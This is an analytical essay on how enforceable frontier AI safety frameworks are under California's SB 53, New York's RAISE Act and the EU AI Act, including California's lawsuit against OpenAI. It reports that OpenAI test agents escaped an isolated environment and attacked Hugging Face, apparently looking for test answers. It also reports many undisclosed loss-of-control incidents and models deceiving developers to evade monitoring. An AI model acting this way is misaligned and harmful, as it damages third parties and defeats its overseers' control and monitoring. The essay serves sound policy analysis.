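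A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify what the company must do when a model crosses one. A company could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessment by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit.

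Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. The law also leaves "material" undefined and requires reasons rather than a list of changes, so the silent revisions that Zhu counted could continue under it.

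With each new model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are confidential, but officials may learn from them about models that nobody outside the company has heard of.

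Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

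SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The defence covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework might escape a penalty for saying it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

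Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may report violations and serious dangers to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to their managers. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a breach does not get these protections, although an older state law protects employees in general when they report violations.

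### A fine worth three hours of delay

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which are at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The invented company from earlier loses $250 million for each month it delays a model, so it loses $1 million in just under three hours. Even if the state were certain to detect a breach, it would have to prove a thousand separate violations before the fines matched the $1 billion cost of a four-month delay. The law has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether each day of non-compliance is a new one.

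Real safeguards can also cost far more than the fine. In August 2026 OpenAI said that tightening security around the training and testing of its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It gave no figure, but a $1 million fine would be trivial for a company of its size.

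A court ruling that a company had broken its own safety rules would hurt it beyond the fine, since customers might leave and other plaintiffs could use the ruling in their own cases. But the fine itself is negligible to a company deciding whether to hold back its best model. SB 53 also provides no way to stop a release, since its only penalty for breaking a framework is a fine. The law is therefore more likely to make companies publish documents and report incidents than to make them delay a release.

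### New York, Illinois and Europe

The rules elsewhere differ most in who enforces them and how much a breach can cost.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
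| EU, AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. The Illinois law goes further than California's because it requires third-party evaluation, while California requires a company only to describe its approach to using third parties.

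The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. This overstates the government's power to verify, because SB 53 gives officials summaries and incident reports but no right to test a model, read internal records or order an audit. The attorney general can investigate a suspected breach, but needs grounds for suspicion first.

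The European fine is large enough to affect a release decision. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion. Facing that fine, the invented company would wait if its chance of being caught were 80 per cent, but not if it were 10 per cent. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

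European law holds a company to its framework less directly than California's does. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. A signatory that ignores its framework breaks the Code. That breach is not an offence in itself, but it suggests that the company is not managing risk as the Act requires.

The public also sees less in Europe. The blogger nomadsvagabonds objects in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that under the Code, information goes mainly to regulators and customers on request, and public disclosure is optional. Signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office, but employees and journalists may have only a summary to compare with what the company does.

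Courts or Congress could still weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. xAI has sued to block another California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that the law forces developers to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, warns that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. SB 53 may be easier to defend because it lets companies redact trade secrets. Companies must describe what they redact and why, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it.

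### Two readings of one clause

The first public dispute over SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

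The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that they were required only if the rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

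A regulator who had read the framework the week before OpenAI's clarification could not have known that the company attached a second condition to the safeguards. OpenAI's description of the statement as a clarification also affected its legal obligations. SB 53 required the company to publish a modified framework and justify it if the new reading counted as a material change, but not if the statement only explained what the text had always meant.

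OpenAI's reading also depends on measuring long-range autonomy, for which it said it had no definitive test. It relied instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. To win a case, the state would have to persuade a court either that the clause had only one condition or that the model met both.

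The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That is normal practice, but it left other companies without guidance on how closely they had to follow their own frameworks.

Two practices from other areas of law could help when a framework is unclear. Courts usually interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. The same rule would give AI companies a reason to write clearly, since they would no longer gain from ambiguity. Tax authorities will often tell a taxpayer in advance how they would treat a transaction. An AI company unsure about its framework could likewise ask the attorney general before a release, if the office had staff who could answer within days.

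### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI says it learned of its part in the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged the attack to be below the law's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law's author, Scott Wiener, said the state had made a mistake in settling for it after the governor vetoed his broader bill in 2024.

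OpenAI, which had not supported the law until after the governor signed it, then asked California to strengthen it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislative session ended, when an amendment was already unlikely.

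The attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws. He announced an investigation in September, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the demand for documents that his office served on OpenAI at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the company and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

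The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. This makes the law broader than SB 53, which lets a company defend a misleading statement as reasonable and made in good faith. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to everyone whose computers OpenAI's agents might attack, and does not depend on what the company said.

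In the deception part of its complaint, the state treats OpenAI's safety promises as false advertising. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight" and tested models in secure environments. The state calls these assurances misleading and says OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public blog posts and redacted messages.

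California's investigation has already produced information that voluntary disclosure did not. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and no court has tested the figures yet. If they are right, OpenAI's public disclosures covered at most a third of the incidents.

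OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI described its own testing inaccurately.

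The outcome of that charge will probably depend on how specific the promises were. A court may treat a claim to have "appropriate" safeguards as an opinion, but it can check a claim of constant oversight against the company's records. In a September review, the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors reading its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Companies may conclude that specific safety promises are legally riskier than vague ones, which regulators can do little with.

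California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, which it could not have obtained under SB 53, and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. Counting 80 incidents as 80 violations would bring the total to only $400,000, but courts can count each misleading message to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for the many misleading communications it had used to market surgical mesh. At $2,500 each, a million violations would cost a single defendant $2.5 billion. Many small fines under a general law can therefore add up to more than the larger fine in a law written for AI.

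### Promises to customers, investors and the state

Private groups can use the same California law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November with three other nonprofits, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The nonprofits want a court order, since private plaintiffs cannot collect the state's civil penalties. They will have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

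Their complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company that expects such statements to appear in lawsuits may say less about the dangers of AI. Courts could limit this effect by punishing companies for what they did or concealed, not for admitting a risk.

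The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive promises nationally, and it has turned voluntary statements into binding duties. After it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, a 2012 settlement barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the deterrent is much stronger once a company is under an order.

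Under securities law, people who buy shares when a company first sells them to the public can sue over a materially false or incomplete statement in its registration document, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's share filing therefore gave it a stronger legal reason to be accurate about its models than a blog post would have. For later statements, investors normally have to prove that the company knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

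Securities law has been applied to false claims about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the crashes, without admitting or denying the findings. But investors can recover only what they lost. If a company breaks a promise to delay a model and its shares rise because the model sells well, its shareholders have no losses to recover, even if the release put the public at risk.

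OpenAI made its 2025 agreement with California because it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return. When the new company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and halt the release of a model.

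The committee has used this authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had also held models up. Many public promises to delay have no such record. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so a regulator cannot tell whether the delays hurt the company much.

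The agreement does less to make the nonprofit independent of the company. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to oversee the company. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so after ten months. The agreement also specifies who makes safety decisions, but not which capabilities should lead to a delay. Its main advantage over a framework is that OpenAI made these promises to the state and cannot drop them by publishing a new version.

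Other governments may get similar chances when an AI company wants to merge, win a public contract or build a data centre. They will lose most of their leverage if they approve the request before negotiating safety terms.

### When drug companies' promises became binding

American drug regulation changed in a similar way in 2007. The trials that lead to a drug's approval are often too small and too short to reveal rare side effects, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked many manufacturers to study their drugs further after approval. Before then, it could require these studies only in a few special cases. Otherwise it relied on the manufacturer's promise, and once the drug was on sale, the manufacturer had little to gain from a study that might show it was dangerous.

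Drug makers often did not complete the studies they had promised. The consumer group Public Citizen looked at drugs approved from 1990 to 1994 whose makers had promised further studies. By the end of 1999, the makers had finished them for only about one drug in eight. In September 2006, according to the FDA, companies had not started about 70 per cent of roughly 1,250 outstanding studies, although many of these were not yet late.

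The 2007 law let the FDA require a study, with a timetable, when the agency had evidence of a serious safety risk. A company that missed the timetable without good cause could face a fine of up to $250,000. If it still did not comply, the fine could double every 30 days, up to a total of $10 million in one proceeding.

In a 2017 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 post-approval studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed just over half of the studies and had not started a fifth of them.

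| | Before the 2007 law | After the 2007 law |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Drugs approved from 1990 to 1994 | Studies dating from 2009 and 2010 |
| Time allowed | At least five years | Five to six years |
| Completed | About one in eight | Just over half |

The difference is large, but the law may not have caused all of it. Public Citizen counted drugs, some of which needed several studies, while Woloshin and colleagues counted individual studies, including some that were still voluntary. The FDA also improved its tracking in those years. The figures are consistent with legal duties making companies more likely to finish what they promise, but they do not measure the size of that effect. They also show that a legal duty is not enough by itself. The FDA has seldom used its power to fine, and a company that expects no fine can let a deadline pass.

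AI legislators can learn more from who decides what a drug company must do. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to specify the study it wants, so a manufacturer cannot promise a smaller one instead. Under SB 53, by contrast, the company still decides what it will have to do. In 2022 Congress also let the FDA require that certain follow-up trials be under way before it approves a drug, because the agency has the most influence while the company is waiting for approval. An AI regulator would likewise have more influence before a release than after it.

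### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A company that can be sued over its framework has a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI's conduct supports this objection. In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate policy. Not For Private Gain compared the two.

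| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches the "critical" level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such rule |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The group does not have this role |
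| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

These differences are serious, though the coalition campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and reads its documents critically. If OpenAI decided to keep developing a model at the critical level, California could not fine it for breaking a rule that appears only in the voluntary document. But a regulator could challenge the omission of internal models, because SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use.

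The voluntary document still has some influence. In August 2026, when an early version of OpenAI's Astra model approached the critical level for cyberattacks, the company paused some of its training and testing. OpenAI had planned to specify safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but had not yet done so. It worked them out during the pause and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. No law required OpenAI to slow down, but the company also decided for itself what was enough to resume.

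Anthropic also keeps two separate documents, the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework dates from December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and had gone through four versions by July 2026. Zhu notes that its commitment to explain material changes within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word.

SB 53 probably did not cause Anthropic to drop its pause commitment in February 2026. The commitment was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic had already written a separate document to meet its legal duties. The company blamed competition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their own frameworks before the law applied. Enforcement therefore probably explains why companies write narrow legal documents, but it does not explain every case in which they weakened their voluntary ones.

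SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk outside its published framework, including in a voluntary policy. If that policy said a safeguard was already in use when it was not, the attorney general could act. But a promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company can say that it meant the promise at the time and later changed its mind.

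A modest promise that a company keeps may be worth more than an ambitious one that it drops. If a company promises to wait four months but has only a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the expected wait is 0.8 months. A one-month promise with a 90 per cent chance of being kept gives an expected wait of 0.9 months, and officials can plan around it. This argument depends on the law making the promise reliable. A $1 million fine would do little to raise either percentage, so companies might promise less without becoming much more likely to keep their word.

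Companies probably narrow their promises more to avoid a lawsuit than to avoid the small fine. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents and can end with a court declaring that it broke its own safety rules. Company lawyers also tend to remove any commitment that isn't required. Keeping fines low would therefore not persuade companies to promise more, and it leaves little to deter them from breaking the promises that remain.

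### The case for minimum content

A legislature can limit this effect by deciding what every framework must contain. Companies could still refuse to promise more than the minimum, but they could not respond to enforcement by promising less than that. The minimum need not include technical details that will soon be out of date. A law could require each framework to name a test result that counts as crossing each threshold, say what the company will do within a stated number of days, cover models used internally, and let an outside assessor check the result. It could also include OpenAI's request that developers monitor models during training.

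*Regulating the Frontier* calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular biology test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a company to choose a test and commit to acting on the result. A technical agency could revise the details every year. The greater danger is that companies would treat the legal minimum as all anyone could expect of them, and that lobbyists would keep it low.

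David Sacks's worry that strict rules protect large developers from small ones applies here too. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by applying its main duties only to companies with high revenue, and a law setting minimum content for frameworks could use the same limit.

Legislators could also require a company's legally enforceable framework to include every safety commitment the company advertises, so that it could not advertise a stronger policy than the one courts can enforce. This might backfire if the law set no minimum commitments, because a company could comply by deleting its voluntary promises.

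A promise to hold back a model would be the hardest item to include. Nobody knows how long the safeguards for a future model will take, so a delay fixed in advance would often be the wrong length. The law could instead require every company to state whether it will delay a model whose safeguards are not ready, who makes that decision, and what evidence it would need to release the model. If a company answered that it would not delay, officials would know this before the model existed and could decide whether they need the power to stop the release themselves.
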